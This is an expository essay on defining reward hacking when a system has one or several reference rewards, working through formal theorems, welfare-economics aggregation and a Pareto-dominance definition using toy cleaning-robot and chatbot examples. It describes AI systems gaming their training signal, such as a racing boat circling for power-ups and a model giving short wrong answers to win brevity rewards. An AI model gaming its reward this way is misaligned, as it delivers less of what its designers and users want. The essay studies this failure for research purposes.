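# Defining reward hacking when there are several reference rewards

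## Reward hacking against one true reward, and the terms needed for several

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can seldom express exactly what they want as a number, so they train the system on a stand-in. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the stand-in reward but leaves the designers with less of what they wanted. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to pick up power-ups and ignores the track. A similar failure occurs outside machine learning when universities reject their most qualified applicants in order to look selective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give both examples in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, along with what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking.

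Their definition compares the reward that training raises with the one true reward. But many systems have several goals. A company wants its chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and a dam operator wants to generate electricity, supply water to farmers and prevent floods. This section explains what the two-reward definition does and why it is so demanding before turning to what hacking means for systems like these.

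### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues begin with a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, and in this example it is just a list of the rooms the robot cleans. Each room has a reward, and the policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the cleaned rooms. When the outcome depends on chance, the average return is used instead, called the expected return and written J. The owner cares about the three rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). The robot trains on a different reward, called the proxy reward.

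Suppose the proxy is (1, 1, 0), because the owner forgot to mention the kitchen. A cleaning plan that scores higher than another on this proxy must clean at least one more of the two named rooms, and it can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so its true return is at least as high.

Suppose the owner mentions only the attic, so the proxy is (1, 0, 0). Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The two rewards rank the plans in opposite orders, so a robot that switches from the second plan to the first raises its proxy score but leaves the house dirtier.

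A proxy that blurs details can fail in the same way as one that omits them. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth (1, 1.5, 2), a flat proxy of (1, 1, 1) is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is no longer safe, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone on the proxy (2 versus 1) but are really worth less (2.5 versus 3).

The definition generalises this. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

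J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so the pair can be unhackable even if the proxy rates two policies equally where the true reward rates them differently, as with (1, 1, 0). The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether the pair is hackable.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they put all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The interesting question is whether a proxy outside these two cases can be simpler than the true reward and still be safe. The cleaning robot suggests that it can, but the example works only if the robot's policy is deterministic. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else. It earns 0.5 on the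 proxy (1, 1, 0) and 0.5 on the true reward, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable once random policies are allowed.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

The robot's dice illustrate a general theorem, and the theorem rests on one piece of bookkeeping. For a given policy, count how often, on average, it takes action *a* in state *s*, with each later step counting for less by a fixed discount factor. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers the policy's visit counts, F(s, a). The expected return is then

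J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. The policy enters the formula only through its visit counts, and the return is linear in them. So one can picture each policy as a point in a space with one axis per state–action pair, and each reward as a direction in that space. Policies with equal return lie on a flat sheet, a hyperplane, at right angles to the direction. (Other authors rescale the counts so that they add up to one and call the result an occupancy measure. The geometry is the same.)

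The counts are needed because the return is not linear in the action probabilities. For example, in a long hallway, a policy that picks left or right once and sticks with it behaves quite differently from one that flips a coin at every step, although both go left half the time.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent, which means they order all the policies in it identically.

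The proof takes two policies that R₁ ranks level and shows that R₂ must rank them level too. It has three steps.

1. Pick a policy inside the open set and draw a line from its visit counts to those of each of the two given policies. Go the same small fraction of the way along each line. The two points reached lie close enough to the start that real policies correspond to them, and because return is linear, R₁ ranks these two level as well.
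2. Through the first of the new points run two hyperplanes, one of equal J₁ and one of equal J₂. If they were different, they would cross there and cut the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one wedge J₁ would be higher and J₂ lower than at the crossing. Some real policy sits in that wedge, so the pair would be hackable. The two hyperplanes must therefore coincide.
3. The second new point lies on the J₁ hyperplane, hence also on the J₂ hyperplane. Scaling back up carries the tie in J₂ to the original two policies.

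If the two rewards tie on exactly the same pairs of policies and never strictly reverse each other, they order all policies the same way. The first two steps use the lemma that a policy giving every action nonzero probability visits every state and can be recovered from its visit counts by dividing F(s, a) by the total visits to *s*. Small changes of policy therefore fill a full-dimensional region of visit counts, leaving no gaps that would allow a safe proxy.

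A later paper on flawed simulators, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), proves the same theorem in a different way. At any policy where the directions in which J₁ and J₂ rise fastest differ, some small step raises one and lowers the other. If the directions are identical at every policy, the two rewards order the policies identically. This proof does not use linearity in the reward, so the theorem does not depend on that feature of the original proof.

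The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem covers it. (The abstract of the 2022 paper shortens this to the claim that one of the two rewards must be constant, but equivalent pairs are also unhackable.) The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that a competent learner would produce. For any margin ε > 0, the policies whose return is within ε of the best contain an open set, and so do the policies that are almost but not quite deterministic.

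For a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 shows that a reward can be unhackable with respect to a true reward R₁ without being equivalent to it. If R₁ is gradually turned into its negative, every strict ranking of the policies has reversed by the end. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which any strict ranking gives way. The ranking is then a tie, and none has reversed yet, so the reward at that moment is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. The theorem covers the robot without dice, which has only eight policies to choose from.

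As first published, Theorem 2 required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. Suppose the robot can only clean the whole house or do nothing. Every reward either ranks one policy above the other or ties them, so any proxy is equivalent to R₁, hackable, or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the same thing happens with any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a single line. The trivial rewards then divide the space of rewards in two, and every path from R₁ to its negative passes through a trivial reward. The corrected theorem states that for any finite set of policies whose visit counts are not collinear, and any reward R₁, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to R₁ without being equivalent to it. The 2026 paper calls the gap a minor oversight, which seems fair, since three policies with non-collinear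 visit counts are enough for the theorem to hold.

Theorem 2 guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but that proxy may be no easier to write down than the true reward. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, the systems that people now worry about most. A language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, and under the usual idealisation training can set those probabilities freely, so Theorem 1 applies instead.

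### What the strict definition is for, and a looser one

If nearly every pair is hackable, calling a pair hackable conveys little. Skalse and colleagues concede this, describing their definition as "strict, arguably too strict" and writing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Much of the problem is that the definition is symmetric. A behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true return makes a pair hackable, just as the reverse does, yet an optimiser is unlikely ever to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that if such a behaviour is *simple*, the agent may come across it early in training and its designers may learn to trust the proxy, before further optimisation leads the agent away from it.

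The definition guarantees that if a pair of rewards is unhackable, training cannot raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, whatever route it takes through the set of policies. This is useful because nobody can predict the route. However, the definition does not measure how much true return could be lost when a pair is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that one cannot infer from a pair being hackable whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic.

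Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that would pick out actual failures, and they had two complaints about the existing ones. First, if somebody trains an agent on the exact negative of the true reward, the true return will fall, but it seems wrong to say that the agent has hacked a proxy, since that reward was never a reasonable proxy. Second, a mediocre policy is disappointing, but calling it hacking requires a threshold below which the true return counts as bad.

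Proxies and hacking are both defined relative to a *reference policy*, the policy one has before optimisation (Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy). A reward is a proxy only if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

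One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But optimising average speed leads the autonomous cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations. The median true return fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380. In their language-model experiment, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

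The cleaning robot shows that, under the looser definition, whether a proxy counts as hackable can depend on the reference policy. Each room is a state that the robot enters once, with two actions, clean or skip. If the reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, its average true return is 1.5. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of about 0.45 with the true reward, so it qualifies as a proxy, but one of its optimal policies cleans only the attic. That policy's true return is 1, which is below the reference policy's average, so this is hacking. The proxy that omits the kitchen has a correlation of about 0.71, and its worst optimal policy cleans two rooms for a true return of 2, so it passes. If the reference policy instead cleans each room with probability 0.9, its average true return is 2.7. The correlation is still positive, but the proxy that omits the kitchen now fails too,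 because 2 is less than 2.7.

This matters when the baseline is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, work on problems without a good reference policy. They instead define a proxy as misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true return than the best achievable. By that definition, a proxy can be misspecified even if its optimal policy beats a bad baseline.

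There is also a dispute about what the correlation condition buys. It constrains the proxy only where the reference policy goes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that proxy and true reward may diverge without limit everywhere else, and that this is where a hard-optimising agent is likely to end up. Laidlaw and colleagues count the same latitude as a strength, since the proxies that people really use do diverge wildly in unvisited places, as average speed did on the on-ramps. The correlation condition describes how a proxy comes to look trustworthy. It was never going to keep the proxy trustworthy under pressure, and for that they add a theorem. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true return over the reference policy is at least

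(1/r) · (gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from that of the reference policy, and the new policy must not visit anything that the reference policy never visits. While the gain in the proxy exceeds the penalty term, the true return cannot have dropped below the baseline. So the looser definition lends itself to diagnosis and to building safeguards, and the strict one to proving when no safeguard is necessary. Both presuppose a single true reward.

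### When the standard is a vector

The dam example comes from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). In the usual workflow they describe, an engineer adds together a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for power and a negative reward for unmet irrigation demand, then trains a policy and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. They object that this search is half-blind and that the sum hides the trade-offs, so an agent that reports a loss of 3.451 units of value has explained very little.

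The alternative is to keep the rewards separate. A *reference reward* is any reward against which people judge the result (it is unrelated to the reference policy, which is a baseline for behaviour). With *m* reference rewards, a policy π has a vector of expected returns, J₁(π) to Jₘ(π), instead of a single number. Unlike numbers, these vectors can't all be ranked from worst to best, but some pairs can still be compared. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reference reward and strictly better on at least one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines this relation formally. The *Pareto front* is the set of return vectors of the policies that no other policy dominates.

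Suppose that a developer can choose among four versions of a chatbot, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 8.3 | yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | yes |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.7 | yes |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | no, B dominates it |

Someone who cares only about these two references has no reason to choose D when B is available. Dominance does not rank A, B and C against one another.

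The two columns of sums do give guidance. *Scalarization* is any rule that turns the vector into one number, and the weighted sum is the most common such rule, according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024). Equal weights favour B, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favour A. Equal weights also put D above A, although something dominates D and nothing dominates A, so ranking high in a weighted sum and being on the front are separate properties.

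The rewards people use to judge a policy can also differ from the ones that train it. A *reward channel* is one of the signals that training combines into the proxy. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on mathematics problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, for format and for length. Hardly anyone wants short, well-formatted answers that are wrong, so it is natural to treat correctness as the reference here and the other two as conveniences. A reference reward can also have no channel. If the engineer at the dam leaves floods out of the reward, people downstream will still judge the dam by its flood risk.

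*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the channels, the rule that aggregates them into the scalar that training optimises, and the true reward, defined as "the criterion against which hacking is judged". A policy can therefore be Pareto optimal among the channels and still be hacking. For example, a model that answers every problem with a very short wrong guess may be Pareto optimal because no other policy beats it on brevity, even though it is useless.

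A simplified version of Li and colleagues' model has two behaviours. A short guess always earns one point for brevity and never earns one for correctness. A worked solution never earns the brevity point and earns the correctness point with probability 0.9, say. The expected total is 1 for the guess and 0.9 for the worked solution, so training on the sum favours guessing. Whether this is hacking depends on the reference reward. If correctness is the only reference, guessing is hacking, because it scores 0 where 0.9 was available. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.52 and brevity 0.48, the guess scores 0.48 and the worked solution 0.468, so the same policy from the same training run is the right one. Li and colleagues find that, in general, the guess is hacking exactly when the success rate times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity.

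They can give that answer because they assume one true reward behind the channels, even if training has no access to it. Without that assumption, the definition does not settle whether the chatbot's move from policy B to policy A is reward hacking or a trade, because it requires a single true reward and there are two candidates. When training on user ratings moves the chatbot from B to A, the ratings rise, helpfulness rises from 7 to 9, and harmlessness falls from 7 to 2. If helpfulness is the true reward, no hacking has occurred. If harmlessness is the true reward, the ratings and harmlessness are a hackable pair under the strict definition, and hacking has occurred under the looser one, provided the ratings initially correlated with harmlessness. One could first merge the two references into a single true reward, reserve the term for dominated outcomes such as D, or object to any loss on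 either reference.

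## The case for combining the references into one true reward

A developer can release only one version of the chatbot. Releasing B (7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness) when A (9 and 2) was available means giving up two points of helpfulness for five of harmlessness, whether or not anyone in the company ever discussed an exchange rate. If every choice of policy trades one reference against another, then whoever chooses has an overall ranking of policies, which a single true reward can represent. Under this *combined-reference definition*, reward hacking still means that the proxy goes up while the true reward goes down. Once someone supplies the weights, we can say whether moving from B to A is hacking. With equal weights it is, because the total falls, but with weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness the move is an improvement.

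A developer's choice tells us less about how they rank the policies than it seems to. If the developer uses a weighted sum, choosing B over A and C shows only that the weight on helpfulness is between 2/7 and 5/7. The choice doesn't even show that the developer uses weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that pays 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. It is therefore trivial that a released policy maximises some reward.

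The argument therefore depends on a ranking of all policies, including those nobody would release. Developers do need such a ranking in practice, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward orders the mediocre policies where training might stop. For this reason, Skalse and Abate treat a task as an ordering of all policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) applies the same standard, largely for the same reason, to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective.

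### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument that the overall ranking should be a weighted sum comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered someone who ranks *prospects*, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, on behalf of a whole society. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
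2. The social preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent between them.

Harsanyi took his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak. Preferences must rank all prospects. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some lottery between P and R must be exactly as good as Q. At least four prospects must differ in rank. Finally, replacing one ingredient of a lottery with an equally good one must leave the lottery equally good. A person who satisfies these axioms ranks prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, possibly plus a constant.

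In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive this using an example with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work for the cleaning robot. Suppose Ann and Bob live in the house. Ann's rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [3, 1, 0], and Bob's are [0, 1, 3]. The owner has to rank the robot's plans for both of them and has no formula in mind. V is the owner's utility, with V = 0 for a house left dirty.

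Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In one plan the robot cleans both the attic and the kitchen on heads and nothing on tails. In the other it cleans the attic on heads and the kitchen on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of a clean attic and Bob has an even chance of a clean kitchen, so both are indifferent. By the third premise the owner is indifferent too, and so

V(attic and kitchen) = V(attic) + V(kitchen).

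Cleaning the bedroom gives Ann 1 and Bob 1. A one-in-three chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen also gives each of them 1 on average, so V(bedroom) must be a third of V(attic) + V(kitchen). If we write V(attic) as 3a and V(kitchen) as 3b, the owner's rewards for the three rooms are [3a, a + b, 3b], which is a times Ann's rewards plus b times Bob's. The only choices left to the owner are a and b. Setting both to 1 gives [3, 2, 3].

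The premises don't require the weights to be positive. An owner with weights of 1 and −1 has the rewards [3, 0, −3] and prefers Bob's kitchen dirty, but still satisfies all three premises. Harsanyi noted that excluding negative weights requires a further postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk exclude them with a stronger third premise, under which a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

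The theorem doesn't supply the weights between people either, and where they could come from is a separate problem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote Harsanyi's reply to those who doubt that comparing different people's utilities means anything. Harsanyi argues that a rational person with too little evidence still acts as if he had assigned probabilities to the hypotheses, and in the same way acts as if he had compared people's utilities. Similarly, a developer who denies having any exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness still acts as if they had one, provided that their choices satisfy the premises.

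### From utilities to rewards

Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart for reinforcement learning. They start with several reward functions and a rule that orders all policies by their expected returns. They then ask whether a single reward could produce the same ordering in the same environment. This reward must be one number (scalar) and depend only on the current state and action (*Markovian*). Their Theorem 1 states that if such a reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also produces the ordering. Such a reward may not exist when, for example, policies are ranked by their lowest expected return across the references, an ordering that no scalar reward can generally express.

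This goes beyond Harsanyi's theorem in two ways. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, but in reinforcement learning an outcome is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and there can be uncountably many of these. His third premise also covers every probability distribution over outcomes, but a policy can produce only some of those distributions. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem fails in general when there are infinitely many outcomes and the set of distributions is restricted.

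It holds for policies because of the geometry of visit counts. Two points in the space of visit counts that agree on all the original returns may not correspond to any policies, but the same scaling step as in the proof about hackable pairs gives two real policies that also agree on all the original returns. The ranking ties these policies, so the single reward ties them too, and by linearity it also ties the first two points. The single return therefore changes only if at least one of the original returns does, and a linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the original returns.

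The proof assumes that two policies with the same vector of returns must tie, but the paper's definition of a ranking rule omits this condition. The definition therefore allows a rule that ignores Ann and Bob and ranks policies by the robot's electricity bill. A scalar reward can express that ranking, but no weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's rewards can. The omission does not affect the paper's own examples, which depend only on the returns. But the missing condition is another form of Harsanyi's third premise, and it means that anyone who combines references needs a complete list of them. If the owner cares about the electricity bill, the bill has to be a third reference.

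The theorem also depends on random policies. Suppose the owner dislikes favouritism and values the rooms at [2, 3, 2], so that cleaning the shared bedroom beats cleaning only the attic or only the kitchen. No weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's rewards ranks the eight deterministic plans this way, because valuing the attic and kitchen equally requires equal weights, and equal weights put the bedroom below both. The condition about ties still holds for these eight plans, since no two give Ann and Bob the same pair of returns, but it fails once random plans are allowed. If the robot cleans the attic with probability one third and, independently, the kitchen with probability one third, Ann and Bob each get 1 on average, the same as from the bedroom, but the owner values this plan at 4/3 and the bedroom at 3.

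### How wrong weights make a proxy hackable

If a combined true reward exists, it is a weighted sum of the references. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable pairs implies that, on the set of all stochastic policies, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to that sum only if it orders all policies the same way. Multiplying the whole sum by a positive number preserves this order, but changing the relative weights does not, unless the references overlap so much that the order survives, as it would if Ann and Bob wanted the same rooms. So a developer can include every reference, measure each one perfectly, and still train on a hackable proxy because the weights are slightly off.

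Suppose the true reward is the equal-weight sum [3, 2, 3], but the proxy weights Ann three to one, which gives [9, 4, 3].

| Plan | Ann | Bob | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| All three rooms | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both rewards, so comparing only the optimal policies would not reveal this disagreement. If the robot's battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, a robot trained on the proxy will clean the attic and earn a true return of 3 instead of 5.

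This can happen even if nobody favours Ann. Suppose she rates the rooms out of nine, as [9, 3, 0], while Bob rates them out of three, and the owner adds up the ratings. The total is [9, 4, 3] again. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so Ann's preferences are the same on either scale, but her influence on the sum has tripled.

A robot that never randomises can tolerate quite a lot of error in the weights. As long as neither person counts for more than twice as much as the other, the proxy doesn't strictly reverse any ranking among the eight plans. Above two to one, several rankings reverse together. Once the robot can randomise, every deviation from equal weights makes the pair hackable. For example, at 1.01 to one the proxy is [3.03, 2.01, 3]. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.995 then has a higher proxy return than cleaning the kitchen for certain (3.015 against 3), but a lower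 true return (2.985 against 3).

That reversal is real but hardly matters. At 1.01 to one, a policy change that raises the proxy can lower the true return by at most about 0.03. At three to one, it can lower the true return by almost 2.67. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition to count a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold ε. The combined-reference definition needs a similar threshold, because nobody knows an exchange rate to three decimal places, and without one every estimated set of weights would be hackable.

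### What the references must already contain

Expected utility theory constrains the reference rewards as well as the person combining them. Under this theory, Ann's [3, 1, 0] means she is indifferent between a clean bedroom for certain and a one-in-three chance of a clean attic. But she may have meant only that a clean attic pleases her three times as much as a clean bedroom, which doesn't imply that she is indifferent between the two options.

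The best-known criticism of Harsanyi concerns the gap between the two claims. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recall that the economist Amartya Sen judged the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. The problem, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it, is that the utilities that describe choices under risk need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a higher sum of utilities than one person with ten and another with none, although total well-being is the same.

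Skalse and Abate show that we usually cannot fix this by rewriting each reference to reflect its owner's attitude to risk. Someone might sensibly prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to the logarithm or the square root of another's. A particular environment may allow an exception, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail to write down the reward.

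Fairness is also a problem for a single true reward. With the true reward [3, 2, 3], cleaning only the attic, cleaning only the kitchen and tossing a coin between them are all worth 3. An owner who prefers the coin toss because it gives both people a chance violates the axiom about lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond among those who have challenged this part of expected utility theory. Skalse and Abate observe that no Markovian reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, and for the same reason none can make the coin toss the only best policy.

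The premises can also conflict when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose the robot could clean the attic on wet days and the kitchen on dry days. Ann puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1, so each expects 2.7. If the robot instead cleaned both rooms on two days out of three, chosen at random, each would expect 2. Both therefore prefer the weather plan, even though its true return is 3 whether it rains or not and the alternative averages 4. Mongin and Pivato (2016) trace this failure of Harsanyi's theorems to a clash between respecting unanimity before the uncertainty is resolved and respecting it afterwards. The two are compatible under risk, when the probabilities are given. A standard reinforcement learning problem has one set of transition probabilities for everyone, so the clash does not arise there. It could arise at the dam, where farmers and the town downstream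 may disagree about the odds of a flood.

Harsanyi suggested that when people's preferences break the axioms, we could instead use the preferences they would have with perfect information and flawless logic. The theorem still applies then, but the true reward depends on preferences that nobody has observed.

### Whether a mistaken exchange rate is hacking

When the robot with the weak battery switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic, its proxy return rises from 7 to 9 and its true return falls from 5 to 3. The combined-reference definition counts this as hacking, but it looks like a transfer from Bob to Ann, since Ann's return rises from 1 to 3 while Bob's falls from 4 to 0. In the boat race, by contrast, going round in circles does nothing for anyone who cares about finishing. If three to one is the true weighting, Ann could likewise say that a robot trained at equal weights hacks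 the reward when it leaves the attic for the other two rooms.

A defender of the definition can answer that whether something counts as hacking ought to depend on the true reward, and that Ann and Bob disagree about what that is. The mismatched rating scales support this answer. Nobody chose the three-to-one weighting, so describing the dirty kitchen as a trade-off would credit the owner with a decision they never made. The failure is real, and the owner has good reason to want a name for it, but "hacking" still seems slightly misleading because it suggests a flaw in what the rewards measure when only a coefficient is wrong.

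The answer works only if the owner's ranking exists independently of the training run. If an owner deliberately sets the weights at three to one and later regrets it, training did what the owner wanted at the time. The argument from deployment has a similar problem. Suppose training moves the chatbot from B to A and the developer releases it. If releasing a policy reveals the developer's true trade-off, the release shows that A was better all along, and no released policy could count as hacking. To call the move hacking, the developer needs weights, or at least a range of weights, chosen before anyone saw the result of training.

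## The case for calling it hacking only when some reference loses and none gains

Without an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer can't say whether moving the chatbot from B (7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness) to A (9 and 2) made it better or worse. A move from B to D (6 and 6) is easier to judge, because D is worse on both. The *dominance definition* uses the term "reward hacking" only for moves like the one from B to D.

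No published paper seems to give this definition a name, but it is a direct extension of the one by Skalse and colleagues. Write J̃ for the expected return under the proxy and J₁ to Jₘ for the expected returns under the reference rewards. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π) < J̃(π′), Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for every i, and Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π′) for at least one i.

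This means π Pareto-dominates π′, but the proxy ranks π′ higher. With a single reference, the last two conditions reduce to J₁(π) > J₁(π′), as in the original definition. For the chatbot, user ratings are hackable if they rank D above B, but ranking A above B isn't enough to make them hackable.

### A verdict that needs no exchange rate

If π dominates π′, someone is worse off under π′ and can object to it. Nobody is better off, so nobody has a reason to defend π′, at least if each person judges policies by expected return. The weighted sum of the references is also lower under π′ than under π, whatever positive weights are chosen later. A proxy that is hackable under the dominance definition is therefore also hackable against every combined true reward with positive weights.

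The definition also doesn't depend on the scale people use for their rewards. When Ann rated the rooms out of nine and Bob rated them out of three, her influence on the sum tripled. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider this a major shortcoming of adding up rewards. People's behaviour doesn't show which scale to use, because two reward functions that differ only in scale lead to the same behaviour. Dominance compares Ann's return under one policy only with her return under another, so her choice of scale makes no difference.

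The drawback is that the definition does not settle most of the choices a developer faces. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice of a policy from the Pareto set "fundamentally underdetermined" when the objectives have no common scale. A supporter of the dominance definition can accept this. Somebody still has to choose between A and B, but a bad choice is a poor trade-off and can happen without the proxy misleading anyone.

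### Ann, Bob and the bedroom

Ann's rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [3, 1, 0] and Bob's are [0, 1, 3]. The table compares three cleaning plans under two proxies. In the last plan the robot cleans both the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.45 and otherwise does nothing.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Proxy [1, 3, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
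| Attic and kitchen | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen, probability 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The proxy [1, 3, 1] is hackable even if the robot never randomises. It ranks cleaning only the bedroom above cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, although Ann and Bob would both rather have the attic and kitchen clean.

The proxy [1, 1, 1] avoids this mistake. To check for others, we can write a general proxy as [x, y, z] and compare every pair of the eight deterministic plans in which one dominates the other. In most of these pairs, the dominating plan only adds rooms, which requires only that x, y and z are not negative. The attic and kitchen together also dominate the bedroom, which requires y ≤ x + z. The remaining pairs add no new conditions. The proxy [1, 1, 1] and many others meet these conditions, so they are unhackable on the eight plans.

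Once the robot may randomise, the proxy [1, 1, 1] becomes hackable. The bedroom scores 1 and the last plan in the table scores 0.9, but Ann and Bob each get only 1 from the bedroom and 1.35 from the last plan. The opposite error can occur when the proxy undervalues the bedroom. Under [1, 0.5, 1], cleaning the attic and kitchen with probability 0.3 scores 0.6 and the bedroom scores 0.5, but each person gets 0.9 from the attic and kitchen plan and 1 from the bedroom.

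The only safe value of y lies in between. As in the derivation of Harsanyi's theorem, a one-in-three chance of both a clean attic and a clean kitchen must be worth the same as a clean bedroom, so the equation y = (x + z)/3 replaces the inequality y ≤ x + z. The rewards that satisfy this equation, with nonnegative x and z, are exactly the sums of a times Ann's rewards and b times Bob's, with nonnegative a and b.

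Some hackable proxies are much worse than others. Under [1, 1, 1], no policy change that raises the proxy return can lower both Ann's and Bob's returns by more than half a point each. Under [1, 3, 1], suppose the robot switches from always cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom, with probability 0.7. Its proxy return rises from 2 to 2.1, while Ann's and Bob's returns both fall from 3 to 0.7.

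A tolerance could separate these cases. Alamdari and colleagues define a relaxed form of Pareto optimality in which a rival policy matters only if it is better for everyone by at least ε. They can use one ε for everyone because they first rescale each person's returns to run from 0 to 1. Ann's and Bob's returns both run from 0 to 4, so half a point is 0.125 on that scale. A tolerance therefore brings back some dependence on scale, though much less than adding up the rewards does.

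### Which policies to compare

A definition of hacking should not require every reference to fall. If it did, a single reference with the same return under every policy would make every proxy unhackable. Suppose a proxy puts a small penalty on cleaning the kitchen, so it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both rooms. Bob loses 3 and Ann loses nothing. This is hacking under the definition above, but it would not be if every reference had to fall.

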